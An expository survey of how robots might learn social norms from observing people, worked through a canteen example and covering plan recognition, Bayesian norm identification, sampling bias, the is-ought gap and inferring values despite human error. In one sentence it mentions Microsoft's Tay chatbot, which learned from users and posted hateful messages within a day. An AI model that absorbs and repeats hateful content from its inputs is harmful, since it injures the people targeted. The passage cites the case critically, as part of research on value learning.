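In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) describe a method for identifying norms that does not rely on sanctions. They first presented it at a workshop in 2013 as a counterpart to sanction mining, for societies whose members largely comply. The learner must know which plans are available to people, such as the possible routes between two places.

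The learner infers what goal a person is pursuing. A planner generates every other way of reaching that goal, and the learner compares them with what the person did. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, changing there becomes a candidate prohibition. If they all pass through the same airport although other routes exist, passing through it becomes a candidate obligation.

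The basic version starts with a list of every conceivable obligation and removes any that a person fails to meet. It also removes a prohibition as soon as anyone violates it. The list of obligations can only shrink, so one violation removes an obligation permanently. If one diner in 100 abandons a tray, the tray obligation has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of surviving 300 recorded lunches. Similarly, a plumber who walks behind the counter once would remove the prohibition on doing so for everybody.

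Short recordings cause the opposite error. After five lunches, a learner still treats anything all five diners happened to do as a possible obligation, including taking a napkin. More lunches should rule out such false obligations, but each also gives someone a chance to break a real one.

To handle violations, Oren and Meneguzzi propose counting the cases for and against each norm and keeping those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If diners return nine trays for each one they abandon, the ratio is 9, so a threshold of 5 would keep the tray norm. But if nine diners in ten also take a napkin, the same threshold would keep napkin-taking as a norm too. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that some of the obligations they find may be informal conventions or may reflect a lack of alternatives.

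The paper reports only an informal test on a simulated road network. When all the drivers complied, the method found the prohibited and required places and manoeuvres, but it also inferred many false obligations if it had seen few journeys. The paper leaves a detailed evaluation to future work.

### Combining reactions with conduct

In 2016, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined the two kinds of evidence. Their learner compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule after each journey it observes:

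new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the reactions × likelihood ratio of the route

Let c be the chance that a violation draws a reaction the learner can see, and f the chance that somebody punishes an innocent act. The probability of a reaction is f + (1 − f)c after a violation, and f otherwise. The tests used f = 0.01 and c = 0.98. With these values, seeing a reaction to a supposed violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, and seeing no reaction divides them by 50.

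For the route, the model includes both people who follow the norm and people who ignore it, as Cranefield and Dhiman's later method does. Those who follow it choose at random among the permitted routes, and the others choose at random among all routes. Suppose four equally convenient routes lead to the tray rack, one of which runs behind the counter. The table gives the factor by which one diner changes the odds that the route behind the counter is off limits.

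| What the robot sees | If 1% of diners ignore norms | If 30% ignore norms |
|---|---|---|
| Another route, no reaction | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| Behind the counter, with a reaction | 0.98 | 29 |
| Behind the counter, no reaction | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

Where people almost always follow norms, a violation is evidence that no norm exists, and this cancels the evidence from the reaction. The robot then learns mainly from the many diners who take another route. Where violations are common, a single reaction provides more evidence of a norm than ten compliant diners.

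The bottom row shows how a gap in the record can lead to errors with this method. A robot that relies on c = 0.98 treats silence as strong evidence that nobody minds. If the microphone was off, the silence contains no information, but the robot still divides the odds by 50. The designer has to set c to the chance that a reaction both occurs and is recorded. If that chance is one in five, a recorded reaction multiplies the odds by 21, while silence multiplies them by 0.8. If reactions are never recorded, both factors should be 1.

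Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 places, where simulated travellers followed norms such as "never enter this place" or "after this place, go to that one next". They repeated each test 50 times. Precision is the share of the learner's own planned journeys that complied with the true norms, so it measures behaviour, as in Cranefield and Dhiman's test. Recall is the share of truly compliant journeys that the learner considered acceptable. After 20 observed journeys, the averages were as follows.

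| Probability of violation | Combined method: precision / recall | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The combined method learned quickly which journeys were acceptable. With 1% violations, recall rose from 43% after one journey to 92% after ten. Precision stayed a little above 60% throughout, so the learner still broke a norm on more than a third of its own journeys. Conditions were also favourable, since nearly every violation drew a visible reaction.

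The case that sanction mining needs violations and plan recognition needs compliance rests more on how the algorithms work than on this experiment. Sanction mining did best at 1% violations, where sanctions were rarest, and plan recognition scored zero even there. Cranefield and colleagues explain that the older methods infer too many norms and so reject every compliant journey. This fits plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 27 norms after 20 journeys, compared with about 18 for the combined method. Sanction mining inferred only 8 to 17, so it must have gone wrong in some other way. The test norms were also written in the combined method's format, which Cranefield and colleagues admit may have put the others at a disadvantage.

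According to Alcaraz's survey, Murali and colleagues later adapted the Bayesian approach from simulation to a database of events between pairs of countries, and found that a model with norms explained the events better than one with probabilities alone. The survey includes no method that works from audio or video, which would capture reactions such as frowns and remarks in a canteen.

### Actions outside the camera's view

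A learner can sometimes infer an action it did not see. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, studied this for a monitor that already knows the norm and only has to detect violations. In their example, three robots serve six offices, and cameras cover some of the corridors. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies.

At the start, the robots are in offices A, D and E. A camera records the first robot moving from A to B, but no camera records the other two moving. A moment later, a camera records the third robot leaving A. It started in E, so it must have moved from E to A. Because A was occupied when it set off, it broke the rule.

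The record fits two possible moves by the second robot, from D to A or from D to E. Since both offices were occupied, the monitor can infer that the robot broke the rule, but not which move it made. If one of the offices had been empty, the monitor could not have determined whether the robot broke the rule, because it accepts only conclusions that hold under every explanation consistent with the record.

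In simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and cameras on 40% of the corridors, a monitor that relied on the recorded moves alone detected 31% of violations. Reconstructing the missing moves raised this to 52%, including 12% where the monitor knew only that a violation had occurred. Reconstruction helps less when agents have more possible actions. In a separate set of random scenarios, it raised the share of detected violations from 53% to 98% with two possible actions, but only from 31% to 39% with 128.

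A robot that is still learning the norm has less to gain. It can use the third robot's move, which can be determined from the record, but only someone who already knows the rule can conclude that there was a violation either way. The robot also deals with people, who have many more than two options and whose actions have less predictable effects than those in the simulation.

Filling the gaps with whatever people usually do inflates both the apparent rate of that behaviour and the number of observations. Suppose the camera loses sight of 20 diners out of 100, and 72 of the remaining 80 return their trays. If the robot assumes that all the missing diners returned theirs too, the calculated return rate rises from 90% to 92%, and the robot counts 20 observations it never made. Criado and Such avoid this by filling gaps only with what must have happened.

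An incomplete record also affects obligations and prohibitions differently. One sighting of a diner at the rack is enough to show that the diner met an obligation, but showing that the diner failed to meet it requires a record of everything the diner did. For a prohibition, one sighting behind the counter proves a violation, while compliance can be proved only with a complete record.

A robot can reconstruct an unrecorded action from the physical traces it leaves. If a tray was on the table at noon and on the rack at five past, someone must have carried it. A frown does not move any objects, so if the camera misses it, the robot usually has no later evidence of it.

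### A rule that has lost its condition

Suppose the canteen's rule is really "return your tray unless staff are clearing the tables", because diners with trays get in the way of the trolleys. 95% of diners return their trays when staff are not clearing, and 5% do when staff are clearing. The camera records the rack but not what the staff are doing.

What the robot infers from this recording depends on how often the exception applies. Assume the robot expects a return rate of 90% under a norm and 40% without one, as in the earlier calculation, and considers only rules without conditions.

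| | Staff clear at 10% of lunches | Staff clear at 30% of lunches |
|---|---|---|
| Trays returned overall | 86% | 68% |
| What the robot concludes | A norm that applies at every lunch | No norm |
| How it then behaves | It gets in the way of the trolleys | It may leave trays on the tables |

In the first case, the robot is 95% sure of the norm after about a dozen diners, and treats those who correctly left their trays as offenders. In the second, the evidence weighs only slightly against a norm. After a few hundred diners, the robot is confident that there is no norm, although nearly everyone is following one. The robot's conclusion changes when staff clear the tables at about 29% of lunches.

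Reactions become confusing too. One diner is criticized for leaving a tray and another for returning one. Without a record of whether staff were clearing, these punishments look random. The timing of the abandoned trays still offers a clue. They come in clusters because they were all left while staff were clearing, whereas trays left by careless diners would be more evenly spread.

Norms often depend on the setting. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), report a study in which 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and listed what one is supposed, allowed or forbidden to do there. Of the seven actions people most often listed for each scene as things one is supposed to do, 95% came up for only one of the eight scenes. For permitted actions, the figure was 84%.

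### Finding conditions and exceptions

If the record describes the circumstances, an algorithm can search for the ones that matter. Alcaraz's ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) learns from a table in which each row describes a situation and records whether somebody performed an action. It presents the result as arguments for and against the action.

Each recorded circumstance, such as "staff are clearing", is an argument that can attack other arguments. Two other arguments represent the action, such as returning the tray, and a standing objection to it. Any circumstance that attacks the objection indirectly supports the action.

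To predict what people will do, ARIA keeps only the arguments that apply in the situation. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that the accepted ones attack, and repeats the process with what remains. If it accepts the action, it predicts that people will perform it. In the canteen, "staff are clearing" would attack "return the tray". If staff sometimes ask diners for help, "staff have asked for help" would attack "staff are clearing", and ARIA would again accept "return the tray". The structure can therefore represent exceptions to exceptions, and a person can see from it why a norm does or does not apply.

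ARIA starts with the action alone and changes one attack at a time, looking for the set of attacks with the lowest score:

score = number of wrong predictions + (number of attacks / square of the number of possible arguments)

Alcaraz trained ARIA on 70% of each of six standard datasets, on subjects such as congressional votes, heart disease and wine, and tested it on the rest. ARIA's average accuracy was 91.5%, against 89.5% for a support vector machine, a standard classification method. ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data, where it scored 79% and the support vector machine scored 58%. On the other five datasets, the support vector machine was ahead by two percentage points on average.

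Another test, closer to norms, used 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test set. In one case, the car could spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. ARIA predicted that people would spare the two, and its stated reasons were that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same on both sides. None of these tests used recordings of people following a social norm in daily life.

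The scoring rule helps explain why undetected subgroups remain an open problem for ARIA. Suppose 60 office workers return their trays, while 40 kitchen trainees leave theirs for their supervisor to collect. If the table does not record who is a trainee, it contains identical situations with opposite outcomes. No set of attacks can correctly predict more than 60 of the 100 cases, and the best available rule imposes the office workers' norm on the trainees.

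In a real table, the rows would also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the weekday or the seat. The second term of the score always counts for less than one wrong prediction, so ARIA ranks a rule higher if it makes even one fewer error, however complicated it is. If most of the trainees came on a Tuesday, it could learn "return your tray except on Tuesdays". Alcaraz saw signs of such overfitting in a variant of ARIA whose accuracy on the heart disease data was only 71%. His survey also covers researchers who group agents by behavior and then look for norms within each group, but he notes that this is hard to do on a large scale.

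Another variant of ARIA adds arguments that apply when a circumstance is absent from the facts. This lets it express more rules, but it can't distinguish "staff were not clearing" from "nobody noted whether staff were clearing".

### Ignorance and evenly divided evidence

Sarathy and colleagues propose a way to distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A robot that has never seen anyone finish a meal might put the probability of a norm of returning trays at about 0.5, and so might a robot that has seen 25 diners return their trays and 25 leave them. The first robot should watch for longer, while the second should look for a condition or subgroup that it has missed.

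Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval [α, β] rather than a single number. They use Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for uncertain evidence in which some belief can remain uncommitted. The lower end, α, is the support for the norm, and the upper end, β, is 1 minus the support against it. The width of the interval is the belief not yet committed either way.

In a simplified version of their update rule, each observation moves both ends of the interval a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if it supports the norm, and towards 0 if it counts against it. With a fraction of one tenth, the intervals for the canteen are:

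| Evidence | Interval |
|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] |
| 10 observations, all in favour | [0.65, 1] |
| 10 observations, alternately for and against | [0.31, 0.66] |
| 50 observations, alternately for and against | [0.47, 0.48] |

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on 360 people's answers about whether various actions were permitted in the pictured scenes. In the library, 42% thought talking was permitted, and the algorithm produced the interval [0.27, 0.64]. It had no answers about using a computer in the boardroom, so that interval remained [0, 1]. Both intervals are centred near 0.5, but the first is 0.37 wide and the second is 1.

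These were answers to direct questions. A robot that watches diners would first have to interpret each action as evidence about the norm, and the width of the interval does not reflect errors in that step. Under the simplified rule, ten observations of one diner narrow the interval as much as one observation each of ten diners. A narrow interval around 0.5 also does not show whether the diners disagree or all follow a rule whose condition was not recorded.

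Sarathy and colleagues also simulated two agents that walk from the library into a boardroom, where everyone considered talking permitted. The first agent always knew which room it was in. The second was unsure near the door and counted what it saw there towards both rooms. The second agent's interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which excludes the true figure of 0.42. It was also narrower than the first agent's interval, because the second agent had counted more observations, some of them from the wrong room.

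## How unrepresentative people and imperfect conduct distort the inferred norm

In the simulation by Sarathy and colleagues, an agent became more confident in a wrong answer because it counted observations from the wrong room. Recordings of unrepresentative people can have the same effect. Recording every diner in the building would still leave three problems: people break rules they approve of, they make mistakes, and some of their norms may not apply to a robot.

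| Source of bias | Example in the canteen | What the robot wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded people differ from the rest | The camera runs mostly at lunch, when diners are tidier than in the evening | Most people in the building return their trays |
| People do things they disapprove of | Most diners take phone calls at the table, although they dislike it when others do | Phone calls at the table are acceptable |
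| People plan badly | Diners mean to return their trays after coffee, then have to rush off | Diners care little about returning trays |
| The norm applies to somebody else | Diners sit at any free table while they wait for a colleague | A waiting robot may occupy a table too |

### Lunch diners and evening diners

Suppose the canteen serves as many evening meals as lunches. Lunch diners return 90% of their trays and evening diners return 30%, so the true rate for the building is 60%. If lunches make up 80% of the recorded meals, the rate in the recording is

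0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

With 20 recorded meals, the 95% confidence interval around this figure would run from about 60% to 96%, which barely includes the true rate. With 10,000 meals, it runs from 77% to 79% and excludes the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which meals the camera recorded and assumes a representative mix of diners, so more footage makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

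The error also changes what the robot concludes. If it expects, as before, 90% of diners to return their trays under a norm and 40% without one, an observed rate of about 69% is equally strong evidence for and against a norm. At 78%, the robot becomes 95% sure of a norm after watching about 22 diners on average. At 60%, it would gradually conclude that there is no norm. In both cases, the robot misses that lunch and evening diners behave differently, perhaps because cleaners collect the trays in the evening.

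How much the choice of people matters depends on how widely they share a norm. Malle and colleagues asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes. Among the eight most common answers, the share of people who named each norm ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These percentages don't measure how many people obeyed the norms. The lower figures could also understate how many people accept a norm, since some may have agreed with it but not thought of it.

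If we take the figures at face value, a skewed sample distorts the less widely shared norms more. Suppose a sample doubles the share of people who are in the minority on each norm. For the most common norm, disagreement rises from 6% to 12%, and a large majority still supports it. For the eighth most common, support rises from 21% to 42%, so a fringe opinion appears to be held by nearly half the community.

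### People missing from robot navigation data

Datasets for machines that move among pedestrians often leave out people with impaired mobility. *PMMA* (2026) notes that public datasets usually sort road users into broad categories such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Few single out pedestrians with wheelchairs, walkers or canes, who are a small share of road users but more vulnerable than others. The paper introduces over 28,000 labelled images to help fill this gap. An earlier collection of more than 17,000 images included people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that it covers only indoor settings such as hospitals.

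Datasets of 3D human motion had a similar gap. According to *Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), no previously published dataset included people with disabilities, although one contained 144 hours of movement. The paper's own dataset contains 2.8 hours of movement by 11 blind or low-vision pedestrians on eight outdoor routes. Many blind pedestrians do not face forward before they step into the road, and some veer in open spaces or explore kerbs by touch. Existing models performed poorly on these recordings.

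This can make a robot break a norm that it has learned correctly. Suppose a robot knows that it should give way to anyone about to cross its path, but has only seen sighted people, who usually look where they are going. It may take a blind pedestrian's averted face as a sign that the person is staying put, and drive on. Kim and colleagues measured how well models reproduce movement, not whether robots give way, so their results do not show how often this would happen. Eleven people are also too few to represent the full variety of blind pedestrians.

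Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, describe a similar scenario for a cleaning robot in a shopping mall. If its training data include nobody with a movement impairment, the robot may mispredict the paths of people who walk slowly and get in their way. This scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible.

The canteen norm may include an exemption that is hard to learn from the data. The employee on crutches cannot carry a tray, and colleagues don't expect it. If only five of 1,000 recorded diners are on crutches, a rule without the exemption misjudges just those five cases. Learning the exemption would barely reduce the total number of errors, so an algorithm that minimises that total may leave it out. The robot may then treat the person it is supposed to help as someone who is breaking the norm.

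Designers can also introduce such biases. Hurtado and colleagues discuss a navigation model that sets the size of the personal space around each pedestrian partly by gender. Its rules never allow the closer of two interaction zones for women. The robot learns from people's reactions, but this changes only the part of the model that describes how well it knows a person, so women who want the robot to come closer cannot change the rule. Another research group tested an assistive robot in a corridor and excluded women from the trials, citing earlier work on gender differences in spatial problem-solving. Such a test cannot show whether the robot works less well for women.

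Hurtado and colleagues propose that robots check for such patterns after deployment. The robot logs its distances, speeds, collisions and mistaken predictions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar episodes. If a group is strongly associated with a characteristic such as age or disability, the system adds a penalty to the reward and retrains the robot. These checks could reveal a gap the designers overlooked, but only after the robot has met the people concerned and perhaps obstructed them. The robot also rarely has data on people's characteristics, so they suggest that a distinct cluster of episodes could instead trigger an alarm for further analysis.

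### Reweighting the recording

When the designer knows how the recorded group differs from the community, a standard statistical correction is to give each observation a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the recording

In the canteen, each recorded lunch gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each evening meal gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The corrected return rate is

0.8 × 0.625 × 90% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 60%

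which is the true figure. The same method works for individual observations if the designer knows the probability that the camera recorded each one. Each observation then gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by that probability, so a meal with a one in ten chance of appearing in the record counts five times as much as a meal with a one in two chance.

The correction costs some precision, because a few observations now count for a lot. For n observations with weights w, the equivalent number of equally weighted observations is roughly

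(Σw)² / Σw²

The 10,000 weighted canteen meals are equivalent to 6,400. If only 20 of the 10,000 had been evening meals, each would have a weight of 250, and the whole recording would be equivalent to about 80 meals. A large dataset with very few people from one group may therefore contain little usable information about the whole community.

Choosing the weights also requires knowing the makeup of the population. If the designer believes that lunches make up 70% of all meals rather than 50%, the corrected rate is 72%, which is high enough for the robot to infer a norm again. The designer also has to know which group each observation belongs to. Time stamps separate lunches from evening meals, but the recording doesn't show which diners are new to the company or grew up in another country.

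Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the recording. If the camera never ran in the evening, the true return rate for the building could be anywhere from 45%, if evening diners return none of their trays, to 95%, if they return all of them. The designer could assume that evening diners behave like lunch diners, but could not check this from the recording. Reweighting also fails if the recorded evening diners are unlike the unrecorded ones, for example because the camera switches off at eight and misses those who eat late.

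Even a correct average may be the wrong thing to learn. A robot that works only in the evening should learn the evening diners' norm, and one that works all day may need both groups' norms. Reweighting helps when the robot must estimate how common a practice is in a mixed community. When the groups have different norms, the robot instead needs to identify which group each person belongs to.

### What people do and what they approve of

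A perfectly representative recording shows what people do, which may differ from what they think people should do. Suppose the speed limit on a road is 50 km/h and 70% of drivers travel at about 60. In a survey, most of the same drivers say that people should respect the limit. The four methods described earlier would handle a recording of this road as follows:

- Imitation learning would produce a car that speeds about 70% of the time.
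- Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that arriving sooner is worth more to drivers than staying within the limit.
- Constraint inference assumes that the demonstrators comply, so it would conclude that 60 km/h is allowed.
- Norm identification by frequency could propose "drive at 60" as a norm, because so many drivers do it.

The social norm may differ from both the posted speed limit and the average speed. Where the limit is 50, drivers might tolerate 60 but object to 75. Their reactions would help to show what speed they consider too fast, but can also mislead. If other drivers honk at a car that keeps to 50, a learner that treats every reaction as a sanction would infer that obeying the limit violates the norm. The honking may come from a few impatient people, while the many who approve of the slower car do nothing a camera could record.

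Malle and colleagues suggest that how uniformly people behave can also help separate norms from shared desires. On a hot beach, many people line up to buy ice cream. They eat it in different ways but queue in a similar, orderly way, which suggests that only the queueing follows a norm. This clue is not conclusive, because the speeding drivers may all travel at nearly the same speed only because each has to keep pace with the traffic.

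What people approve of is a fact about them, so more evidence can help researchers infer it when their conduct doesn't reflect it. For example, researchers could ask drivers what they think of speeding, or observe how they respond to different speeds. It is harder to determine whether the robot should do what people approve of.

### From what people approve of to what is right

The philosopher David Hume argued that statements about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. For example, "everyone here returns their tray" does not entail "you ought to return your tray". That conclusion also requires a premise about what ought to be, such as "you ought to do what everyone here does".

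Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this argument to methods that learn values from human behaviour. The same recorded choice of option A over option B could reflect a moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence what the machine does later. Spizzirri concludes that more behavioural data cannot resolve the ambiguity, because what people choose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

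This argument combines two problems, and more data could help with only one of them. Further observations could distinguish a whim from a moral commitment, because the two often lead to different behaviour on other occasions, for instance when the choice becomes expensive. But no observation can show that a commitment is morally correct. The argument is therefore strongest against a designer who expects the robot to discover what is right. It is weaker against one who only wants the robot to learn which conduct the canteen's regular diners expect, because those expectations are facts.

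One reply is that the designer can supply the missing premise and use data only to fill in the details. For instance, the designer might assume that people have a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes, and estimate it from their behaviour. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, since assuming that human values have this form is already a normative commitment. That seems logically right, but the method can still be useful, because a premise such as "in the canteen, follow the diners' rules unless they harm someone" is easy to state, and people can debate and revise it. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that somebody monitors, which would include many canteen robots.

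The gap matters more when a community approves of something unjust. Suppose diners never let the cleaners sit at the tables by the window, and everyone, including most cleaners, treats this as normal. A robot could learn this norm accurately from an unbiased recording and then help enforce it. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about human data in general. It argues that such data contain the moral blind spots of their time and that AI systems could entrench them by influencing what people believe. It cites the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress such systems could hold back.

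### Testing learned norms against moral principles

A system could check the norms it learns against moral principles from outside the data. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argues that without such principles, a system learns sound norms only if its data happen to be morally sound, and would learn the opposite just as readily from bad data. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people it talked to and was posting hateful messages within a day. Olson says that the algorithm by Sarathy and colleagues has the same weakness, as does one of Olson's own earlier systems.

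Under this proposal, the robot would treat each observation as evidence of what people there think one should do. To decide what it should do itself, it would also look for a justification that leads back to a basic principle, such as not harming others. Olson expects this to work for moral norms but not for conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, which have no deeper basis and which an agent can learn only from other people. The tray norm probably falls in between, because the choice of rack is a convention but leaving extra work for the kitchen staff could be a moral matter.

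Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used to find out whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The test for a machine has three steps:

1. Train the system on descriptions of situations with correct judgements, then ask which actions are permissible and trace its justifications.
2. Train it further on a second dataset that reverses those judgements and adds false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop.
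3. Ask again. The system should now accept what the new data permit for conventions, but its judgements about moral violations should not change.

In the canteen, a robot should stop returning trays if nobody in the new data expects it to. It should still refuse to push people out of the way, even if pushing is acceptable in the new data. Olson also recommends allowing the answer "uncertain", so that a system without relevant evidence does not have to guess. The paper reports no results from the test, so it offers a way to measure whether a system depends on its data but no evidence that any system passes.

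One objection is that the principles come from people too, so a designer who installs them merely ranks the designer's opinion above the diners'. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. This helps with "do not harm others", but abstract principles leave much undecided, and Olson concedes that an agent would need a lot of experience to work out what counts as harm. With the rule about the window tables, for example, a robot would have to recognise that keeping people away from a table can harm them even if nobody complains.

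Malle and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from the community. They also mention Tay, but note that children face bad teachers too. They think designers have to trust the rest of the community to offset bad teaching, and correct any robot that still goes wrong. That trust is reasonable when the bad examples come from a few people, but it offers less protection when the whole community shares the unjust norm, the case Olson's principles are meant to address.

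In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) warn that learning from others without evaluating their behaviour can perpetuate injustice. They tested how explicit principles affect learning in a simulation where agents gather berries of different colours, some more plentiful than others, and can throw berries to one another. After each action, an agent checks whether the action improved or worsened total welfare, the position of the worst-off agent, and equality. Each check produces a positive, negative or neutral signal, and the agent adds the average of these signals to its ordinary reward.

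The combined method produced a Gini index of 0.37, compared with 0.43 for purely selfish agents. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1. The worst-off agent ended with an average of 2.8 berries instead of 2.1, and the total number of berries rose from 69 to 79. When agents were guided only by equality, the worst-off had more, with 3.2 berries, but the group gathered fewer in total. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe the results as preliminary. The agents also learned by trial and error rather than from demonstrations, so the experiment shows that principles can influence what an agent learns, but not that they can correct an unjust norm learned from others.

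### When a mistake looks like a value

People also fail to do what they want. Suppose diners in the canteen plan to finish their coffee before returning their trays, but regularly underestimate how long that will take. When their next meeting starts, they hurry off and leave the trays behind. A learner that assumes people act on their values would infer that these diners care little about returning trays.

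Most inverse reinforcement learning allows for some mistakes, usually by assuming, as in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, that people are more likely to choose better actions. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations. But the coffee drinkers' mistake always leads to the same result, so more observations only strengthen the wrong inference.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes too late. A learner that knows people underestimate how long such tasks take can correct for this, but one that assumes a different bias may make its inference worse. If it attributes the delay to a preference for short-term rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

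Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone cannot separate values from mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

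p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce π regardless of the reward. A complete record of the diners' behaviour would therefore be compatible with any values whatsoever. In the canteen, all of the following explanations predict every action correctly:

- The diners want nothing in particular and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
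- The diners want to do exactly what they do at every moment, including leaving their trays when they are late.
- The diners want the opposite of what they do and always choose the worst available action.

In the earlier two-door example, moving the lifts could help distinguish a ban from a convenience. Here, observing people in more situations may not help, because each explanation can be paired with a planner that also fits the new situations. The mistake could also be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result showing that, whatever policy the robot adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. If the robot cannot rule out any reward function, a loss that large remains possible.

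Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to identify what people want, or even to distinguish it from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three odd explanations above are very short once the behaviour is known, since each adds only a simple rule to it. Reversing both the reward and the planner of the true explanation also takes very little extra code.

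By contrast, a realistic account of human error would need many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer than the odd accounts, though they offer this part as a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

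People can still judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, connect the result to Hume's argument, and hope that a learner given a few of them could infer the rest from data. In the canteen example, a designer might assume that people's unhurried choices reflect their values better than their hurried ones. The robot could then give more weight to lunches with no meeting afterwards, but it could not have derived that assumption from the recordings.

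### Learning how people go wrong

Shah and colleagues tested how much a learner can find out about people's biases given some assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In one version of their method, the learner also knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It uses those tasks to train a neural network that imitates the demonstrator's planning, then works backwards through the network to infer the rewards in the other tasks. In the second version, the learner knows none of the rewards, but starts with a network trained to plan well and adjusts it to fit the demonstrations.

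The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some were overconfident about where a move would take them, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small rewards nearby. Each type also came in a version that made random errors. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations in total, and Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum possible reward it could earn by acting on what it had inferred.

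| Demonstrator | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes random errors | Network learns the biases, with some known rewards | Exact planner assumes near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Gives in to nearby rewards | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Random errors only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
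| Nearby rewards and random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Among the methods that use a neural network to plan, learning the biases worked best on average. The version without known rewards came close, at 86.4%. When Shah and colleagues removed that version's initial training in good planning, its average fell to 2.6%. This drop is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the learner no longer had a basis for choosing a sensible explanation over its opposite.

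Shah and colleagues cautiously concluded from the last column that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases, since an exact planning algorithm that ignored those biases often did better. The table supports this for demonstrators who made no random errors. But for those who made only random errors, the exact planner earned less than 10%, and its average over all types was well below the learned model's. Real diners surely make random errors, so the case for learning biases looks stronger than that conclusion suggests.

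The experiment differs greatly from a real canteen because all of the demonstrators were simulated and the researchers already knew what each one wanted. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks. For example, a diner may plan a perfect route to the tray rack but badly misjudge how long coffee takes.

### Norms that people apply to robots

Even a complete and error-free account of human norms might not be enough to determine how a robot should behave. Many norms apply only to people in certain roles, as in the earlier example of the teacher and the pupils. Malle and colleagues include the agent's own role, such as assistant or guest, among the contextual features that a norm-following machine needs to recognise. A robot in a canteen also has to deal with belonging to none of the groups it has observed.

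Copying the diners could lead to two kinds of error. The robot might take liberties that people allow only each other, such as sitting at a crowded table or joining a conversation. It might also obey restrictions meant only for diners. Diners aren't allowed behind the counter, for example, but the kitchen staff may prefer the robot to collect meals there, as they do.

Hurtado and colleagues note that even if women prefer to keep a larger distance from other people, they may not want a robot to stay further away. A robot that applied this preference to itself would treat women differently for no good reason, and if it were guiding them through a shopping mall, it might lose contact with them. Conversely, people who let a colleague stand close behind them in a queue may dislike a heavy machine in the same place.

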